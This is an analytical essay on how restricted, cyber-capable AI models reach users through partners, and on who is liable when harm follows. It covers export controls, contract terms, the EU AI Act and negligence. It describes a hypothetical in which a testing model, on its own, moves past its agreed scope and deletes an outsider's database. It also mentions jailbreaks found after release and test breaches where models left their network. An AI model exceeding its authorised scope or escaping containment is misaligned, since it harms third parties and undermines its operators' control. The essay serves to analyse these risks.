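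Government review would also take a lot of work. At one working day each, reviewing the 2,000 organisations and workspaces approved for Daybreak would take one official about eight years, or a team of 16 about six months. By then many of the organisations would have new owners, staff or clients. Government review is therefore more realistic for a hundred operators of critical infrastructure than for the thousands of companies that partners serve.

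Delay also hurts defenders. About 200 organisations, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia, had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing in early June. The first to regain access had gone two weeks without Mythos 5. If attackers get a comparable open-weight model after four months, that is more than a tenth of the defenders' lead, though the real loss was smaller because they could still use older models. Others waited longer. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to more American and international partners, even though Commerce had formally lifted the controls. When a foreign defender finds a flaw in software that Americans also use, American networks benefit too.

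These objections apply mainly to open-ended, secret selection. A fairer scheme would cover only models above a published level of capability, set a deadline for each decision and give refused organisations reasons and a right of appeal. It would also expire once comparable models were widely available. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

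### The proposal to identify cloud customers

Commerce had already proposed in January 2024 that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have to collect each customer's name, address, contact details, payment method and network addresses, and identify its beneficial owners, including anyone with at least 25 per cent of the business. This threshold for identifying owners is half the one in Anthropic's ownership ban, which denies service to companies with certain owners.

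Under the proposal, an American cloud company would have to make sure that its foreign resellers ran their own identity checks, and stop working with any that didn't. If a reseller in Singapore sold Amazon's computing power to a firm in Malaysia, the reseller would have to identify the firm and keep records. Amazon would not necessarily have to check the firm itself, but it would be responsible for the quality of the reseller's checks and would have to be able to describe the reseller's procedures to Commerce.

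Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Commerce would have gained the power to ban or restrict accounts linked to particular foreign countries or people. The department proposed exempting companies with a good abuse-prevention programme from the identity checks, which made sense for firms that could detect criminals more reliably from their behaviour than from their documents.

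The proposal appears never to have become binding. Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks rest mainly on an order he signed in January 2021, so Commerce may still be able to revive that part.

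Even a final rule would have done little to help Anthropic in June 2026. A cloud host following it would have learned that an account belonged to a Canadian insurer, but not that one of an American insurer's 50 users was Canadian. The rule was also designed for customers who rent computers on which they can run software of their choice. People who only send questions to Claude use software that the host has already set up, so many users of hosted models would probably fall outside the rule. Its most useful idea for partner networks is that the company at the top should check how its resellers identify customers, a duty that a developer can put in its contracts without waiting for Commerce.

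### Other federal measures

Apart from state law, American developers and their partners have faced a mixture of unfinished, unenforced and voluntary federal measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer-identification proposal, January 2024 | Identity checks on foreign customers, including those of foreign resellers | Apparently never made final |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Exports of the weights of advanced closed models | The Trump administration chose not to enforce it |
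| Remote Access Security Act | Power for Commerce to control remote access to items under export controls | A bill before Congress in mid-2026 |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Government testing of advanced models before release | Voluntary for developers |

The Remote Access Security Act could settle much of the argument about Commerce's authority. Mondaq presents the bill as evidence that the department lacks the power it used in June, since Congress would have no need to grant a power that already existed. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. If the bill became law, Commerce would have clearer authority to restrict access to a hosted model, provided the model itself was subject to export controls. Developers would still have no better way to find out the nationality of a partner's customers.

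President Trump's order of 2 June set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. A month of testing is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model that partners have already built into their products. But developers may decline to take part, and Commerce used its compulsory powers against Anthropic only ten days after the order. Testing before release will also miss some jailbreaks. Anthropic ran thousands of hours of tests with the American and British governments, among others, before it launched Fable 5, and Amazon's researchers still found a new jailbreak technique within days.

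Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a more predictable approach, in which Commerce publishes the technical features that make a model subject to export controls. The department could use its existing temporary category for unclassified items to cover powerful cyber models. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence, and partners could plan for one in their contracts. But Commerce would have to update the published features often as open-weight models caught up.

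## Who answers for harm done through a partner?

Export controls determine who may use a model, but they don't compensate a company whose systems a partner has damaged. Contracts divide the cost of such damage among the companies in the distribution chain and shift most of it away from the developer. Liability law determines whether someone who signed none of those contracts can make any of the companies pay.

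### What the contracts pass down

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer may build Claude into products for its own users but is responsible for all activity under its account. Those users must also follow Anthropic's usage policy and regional rules, and the customer must warn them that the model's factual claims may be false. If Anthropic asks, the customer must help verify its identity and how it uses the service.

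Similarly, OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids customers to let their end users break the law, violate OpenAI's policies or bypass its safeguards. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. The passages ConductAtlas quotes make the customer solely responsible for obeying sanctions and export-control laws when it uses the service.

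Partners often pass these duties on with a single sentence and a link. Software vendor Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) makes the models Hyland offers through Amazon Bedrock subject to Amazon's terms and those of the model makers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* quotes wording from three software contracts that binds the customer to the "most current version" of Anthropic's terms. The customer therefore agrees to changes it hasn't seen, which Anthropic can normally make on 30 days' notice.

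A link is easy to include and gives the partner clear grounds to cut off a customer who breaks the rules. But the customer's technicians may never open it, and the general terms don't require anyone to ask who owns a system before testing it. Agreements for restricted models may well add that requirement.

A cloud host can add another contract. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* states that Anthropic sells the Claude models on Bedrock under its own terms, while Amazon sells the Qwen models developed by Alibaba. A Bedrock customer could have one contract with Amazon for the platform and another with Anthropic for the model. If something goes wrong, the customer first has to work out which company was at fault.

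### Indemnities, caps and suspension

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs if an outsider sues them. A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. The table compares the standard terms. OpenAI's are from the May 2025 version, and AWS's are from its customer agreement and from clauses and summaries in ConductAtlas' *Customer indemnifies AWS for third-party claims from use* and related records.

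| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for activity under the account | The customer | The customer | The customer, even for unauthorised activity, unless AWS's own breach caused it |
| Outsiders' claims that the company covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Use that breaches the agreement; the customer's content and applications | Inputs; use that breaches the usage policy or certain other terms | Any claim over the customer's or its end users' use |
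| General liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months for the service concerned |
| Main grounds for suspension | Legal requirement, customer's breach, security emergency | Legal prohibition, breach by the customer or a user, risk to the service | Risk to the service or others, breach by the customer or an end user, unpaid fees |

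Under the OpenAI and Anthropic terms, the liability cap does not apply to either side's indemnities, but these cover very different risks. A security vendor that pays a developer $200,000 a year can generally recover no more than that amount if the service fails and the vendor sues, and usually nothing for lost profits. But if one of the vendor's users breaks into a stranger's network and the stranger wins $3 million from the developer, the vendor may have to reimburse the full amount. The developer's indemnity would not cover the vendor's loss, because the stranger's claim is not about intellectual property.

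Anthropic loses this protection to the extent that a claim arises from its own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law, but ordinary carelessness is not listed as an exception. OpenAI asks more of its customers in one respect, because they must cover claims related to their applications even if nobody has broken OpenAI's rules.

Partners with restricted models may get even less protection. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude previews and early-access services from all the company's indemnities. They also withdraw the indemnity for copyright and similar claims over a model's output if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. It is unclear whether turning on reduced refusals with OpenAI's approval counts as disabling or ignoring those features, so a partner should get the answer in writing.

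A strong buyer can change these terms. In the version for US government buyers that the federal purchasing agency approved in April 2026, OpenAI dropped the customer's indemnity and gave up the right to suspend service for a policy violation alone. It can still suspend service to meet legal requirements or in a security emergency. A five-person testing firm is unlikely to get the same concessions.

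Suspension protects outsiders faster than a lawsuit, but it can hurt innocent customers. ConductAtlas quotes an AWS clause that lets AWS suspend a customer or an end user immediately on notice. Anthropic can suspend a customer's whole service because of one user's breach, and accepts no liability for the resulting losses. OpenAI can first ask the customer to suspend the offending end user, and steps in if the customer doesn't act promptly. It may suspend the whole service if the customer itself has broken the terms.

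### When a partner promises more than it receives

The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 shows how a partner can owe its customers more than it can claim from the developer. A partner that had promised 99.9 per cent availability for a feature built on Fable would have been allowed about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month. Fable was off for more than two weeks. The partner might have owed its customers refunds, but Anthropic's standard terms gave it no claim for losses from the suspension.

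Partners try to pass this risk on. According to a Mondaq article about contracts for AI agents, they usually argue that they buy access on the developer's standard terms and can't negotiate them. They also say they don't know when the developer will alter or withdraw a model, can't see what it was trained on, and can't test every possible result. Any promise they make to a customer, they argue, may leave them with a loss they can't recover from the developer.

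According to the article, a supplier remains responsible for the subcontractors it chooses. The customer didn't pick the model, often has no contract with its developer, and pays the partner for a complete service. Cloud computing led to the same dispute. Suppliers first compared a failure at a big cloud company to a power cut, for which nobody would blame them. Their customers objected that the suppliers had chosen the cloud company and built their products around it. Over time, suppliers dealt with the risk through backup systems, insurance and higher prices.

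This is a good argument for holding a partner to its promises, but the comparison with cloud computing is imperfect. A cloud failure usually stops a product from working, whereas when a developer retrains a model, the product may keep running but make different decisions. A second data centre protects against an outage, but the partner can only catch changed decisions by testing the new version before customers use it.

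Mondaq's article therefore argues that a partner can't guarantee that a model will never issue a bad command, but can promise to protect customers' data, restrict what an agent may do and keep a record of its actions, all of which it controls. For a penetration test, a security firm could accept full responsibility for any command sent outside the agreed addresses and limited responsibility for damage inside them. A customer with enough bargaining power might also get direct rights against the developer, but the article treats these as an addition to the partner's responsibility.

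### Roles under the EU AI Act

Contracts cannot remove duties that the law imposes. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role, and a company may have more than one role.

| Role | Meaning | Example in a partner network |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name | OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Downstream provider | Builds a model into an AI system and supplies that system | A security vendor that sells a testing tool |
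| Distributor | Makes another company's AI system available in the EU | A reseller of that tool |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes | A managed service provider that runs tests with the tool |

Under Article 25, a distributor or deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on such a system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A consultancy that turned a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants would probably take on a provider's duties. The original provider would then have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out that kind of change.

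Article 25 will rarely affect a penetration-testing tool, because the Act's high-risk list covers areas such as employment, education and the safety of critical infrastructure. According to the Act's preamble, components used solely for cyber security do not count as safety components. A tool that can break into a hospital's network may therefore carry fewer duties under the Act than one that sorts job applications.

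Responsibility for the model itself can also pass to a partner, but only after a very large modification. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, the partner would need to use more than 10²⁶. A security firm that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand of its own reports would use a tiny fraction of that. Even a partner that exceeded the threshold would have to meet the basic documentation duties only for its modification.

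Under these rules, the developer keeps most legal duties for the model. That makes sense for the model's training and built-in safeguards, which a partner can't inspect, but less sense for the choice of targets, which the partner controls and the Act barely addresses.

### What the developer must do after release

Article 53 requires the developer to give downstream providers enough documentation to understand a model's abilities and limits, and to keep fuller technical records for the authorities. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk.

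OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance. Signatories keep monitoring a model after release, and the risks they must assess include help with cyber attacks. They have two days to make a first report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cyber security breach.

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. If a partner takes three weeks to mention an attack, the developer can report within five days of hearing about it, but the report will still come almost a month after the attack. The code encourages developers to tell downstream companies how to report incidents, but it does not bind those companies. The developer has to set them a deadline by contract, and a 24-hour deadline would leave the developer time to investigate.

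Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Unless' *Model access is a supply chain* (2026) reports that the Office sent its first requests for information late that month, asking some developers how they monitor models once they are public. The Office can also evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it from the market, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unless has a commercial reason to stress the danger of withdrawal, because it sells a service that switches between models, but partners already experienced one withdrawal in June.

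A fine goes to the authorities and does not compensate the victim. The Commission proposed a separate directive on civil liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025. Victims in the EU therefore rely on national negligence law and the rules for defective products.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI software customers use over the internet. The manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses.

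If a partner's product caused harm, the victim could sue the vendor as its manufacturer. The developer might also be liable as the maker of a defective component, and each company would then be liable for the full amount. The victim could collect from whichever had the money, and the two companies would settle their shares between themselves. Neither could use a liability cap against the victim. A company that substantially changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as a manufacturer.

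The directive also helps victims prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. This matters for AI because an outsider usually cannot see the model's instructions or the logs.

However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, including injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use for work. If a testing tool strayed into someone's home network and wiped their family photographs, they might have a claim, but a business that lost its customer database would not. The directive also treats pure information differently from software, so a written report describing a flaw is probably not a product, even if a criminal later uses it. Most victims of a misdirected penetration test will be businesses, which will need another way to seek compensation.

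### Negligence and the American state laws

For an American business, the most obvious claim is negligence. The business must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. The easiest claim is against the person who entered the wrong address. A developer can argue that it was too far removed from the event and that someone else's misconduct caused the harm. The victim can reply that the developer restricted the model because it foresaw such misconduct, but that does not prove the developer's precautions were unreasonable. Many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial loss, and the parties may dispute whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

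The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims of unauthorised access sue for compensation. It could apply to a technician who knowingly entered somebody else's system. It is much less useful against companies higher up the chain, because it rules out claims for negligent software design.

State laws on frontier AI mostly do not apply to partners. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish safety information and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. A security vendor that only sends requests to such a model is not covered, however large it is, because it did not train the model.

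New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI. A partner there should check whether the law's definition of a developer could include a company that adapts a model, since reselling or using a model is different from training one.

These laws could still help a victim indirectly. If a developer ignores its published safety plan, a lawyer could use the plan as evidence of what reasonable care required. But under California's Act, the state's attorney general pursues civil penalties, so a victim doesn't receive compensation.

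Another Californian law, AB 316, is more relevant to partners. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault. A vendor whose agent attacks the wrong company must therefore explain its own precautions.

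### A test that hits the wrong company

In a hypothetical American case, a security vendor builds a developer's restricted model into a testing tool. Managed service providers can use the tool to start tests but cannot write their own prompts. A chain of garden centres hires a local provider to test its online shop, under a contract that limits the test to the shop's own server.

The provider's technician notices that the shop gets its delivery slots from a courier's server. He adds that server to the test and ticks a box confirming that the courier has agreed, although nobody has asked the courier. The model finds a flaw and runs a command that deletes the courier's delivery database. The courier spends $300,000 on repairs and loses $1.5 million in business.

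| Party | Knowledge | Control | Contract duty | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's abilities and, if it has the logs, the vendor's requests; not the agreed scope | Refusals, filters and the vendor's access | Supply the service on the agreed terms | A possible but difficult negligence claim, whose cost it can try to pass to the vendor |
| Vendor | How the tool works and which addresses users enter | Which targets the tool accepts, and the provider's access | Keep to the approved use and answer for its users | A negligence claim over the tick box, and the developer's indemnity |
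| Managed service provider | The agreed scope, and that the courier was outside it | The target list and the start of the test | Test only the shop | The strongest negligence claim, a claim for unauthorised access, and claims by the vendor |
| Garden-centre chain | Which systems it owns and which suppliers it uses | Permission to test its own systems | Describe its systems accurately | Little, unless it asked for the wider test |

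The technician's employer is clearly most at fault, but it may not have $1.8 million. Suppose its only money is $1 million of insurance that covers the claim, and a court puts 70 per cent of the blame on it and 30 per cent on the vendor. The employer's share is then $1.26 million and the vendor's is $540,000. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the courier receives $1.54 million, which is $260,000 short. In a state where either defendant can be made to pay the full amount, the courier receives everything, but the vendor pays $800,000 of it.

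The vendor would struggle to recover this money from the developer. The developer's indemnity does not cover break-ins, and any claim for breach of contract would be capped at one year's fees. If the courier had also sued the developer and won, the developer could have recovered its share from the vendor under the vendor's indemnity. The vendor could in principle claim against the provider, but by then the provider has no money left.

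The model's restricted status weakens the vendor's position. OpenAI, for example, states that its exceptions for otherwise prohibited uses "apply only to the approved partner, use, and conditions". If the developer in this case used similar wording, approval for authorised tests would not cover the attack on the courier. The vendor would also find it hard to call the misuse unforeseeable, because the developer restricted the model in large part to prevent unauthorised tests.

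The answer changes if the technician enters only the shop's address and the model moves on to the courier's server by itself. The technician did what the contract allowed, so the case against his employer is weaker. The vendor could have blocked its tool from connecting to a machine outside the scope, but did not. The developer may have known from testing that the model tended to exceed its instructions. OpenAI makes users of its agent features responsible for the actions the agents take on their behalf, but a clause like that only divides costs between the parties, and the courier can still sue.

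In 2026, test breaches involving Irregular, a contractor that evaluates AI models for developers, raised a similar question. Irregular is not a distributor, but the breaches are relevant because an evaluator and a developer can each control part of what goes wrong. The party that builds the test network should confirm that the model cannot leave it. The party that supplies a model with fewer safeguards should disclose any tendency to exceed its instructions and ask for proof that the network is closed. If both fail, a public apology by one does not show that the other was blameless or determine who has to pay.

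### Should duties follow knowledge and control?

In both versions of the courier case, it seems fair to give each duty to the party that knows about the danger and can most easily prevent it. The technician knew the agreed scope, so he had to respect it. The vendor controlled what the tool would accept, so it had to enforce the scope in software. The developer knew the model's weaknesses, so it had to warn the vendor.

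This rule can encourage companies to avoid learning about misuse, since they are responsible only for what they know about. A developer has a reason to leave the logs with a cloud host, a vendor to replace proof of ownership with a tick box, and a service provider to avoid asking its client awkward questions. But a company may also limit what it sees for good reasons, such as customers' privacy, so a lack of records is not proof of bad faith.

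Under negligence law, courts judge a company by what it should have known, which partly solves this problem. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. A company is probably careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than this expected harm.

The vendor in the invented case could check ownership by having the customer place a code on each server before a test, which someone who doesn't control the server normally cannot do. If the vendor's tool runs 10,000 tests a year and each check costs $20, the checks cost $200,000 a year. If one in 5,000 unchecked tests damages an outsider, at an average cost of $500,000, there would be two accidents and $1 million of harm a year without the checks. If the checks prevent 80 per cent of that harm, the vendor spends $200,000 a year to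 save others $800,000.

If the vendor were liable only for what it actually knew, it would save the $200,000 by skipping the check and could leave the losses to others. If it also had to pay for harm from problems that a reasonable check would have revealed, the check would be worth buying. This calculation depends on the rate of accidents, which a vendor can know only if it records them. A vendor that keeps no records can argue that the risk seemed too small to justify a precaution.

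Some duties should therefore apply regardless of what a company knows. Every partner that runs attack-like tests could be required to confirm who owns the target, record who approved the test and keep that record for a fixed period. A company that failed to do so would have to prove that it was not at fault. The EU's directive already applies a similar presumption when a company refuses to disclose evidence, but this one would go further because it would apply to companies that never created the evidence.

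Control needs the same treatment, because a company can give it up on purpose. A developer's engineers may help a partner design its product, as OpenAI's do in its cyber programme, and so learn how the product could go wrong. If this made the developer liable, but a rival that approved partners without reviewing their products was not, the law would punish the more careful company. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the developer had a reasonable opportunity to review the product, and by counting a real review in its favour.

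Companies shouldn't each have to know everything. The developer needs to know only that its partner's ownership check exists and works, which it can learn from an audit. It doesn't need the garden centres' customer records for that, and copying them up the chain would create new targets for thieves.

Even when blame is divided correctly, the victim may not get paid. In the courier case, requiring the service provider to carry $2 million of insurance against mistaken tests would have covered the shortfall. Such insurance may be expensive for a small firm, but the firm could learn something about the risk of its work from the price, and so could the vendor deciding whether to let it use the tool.
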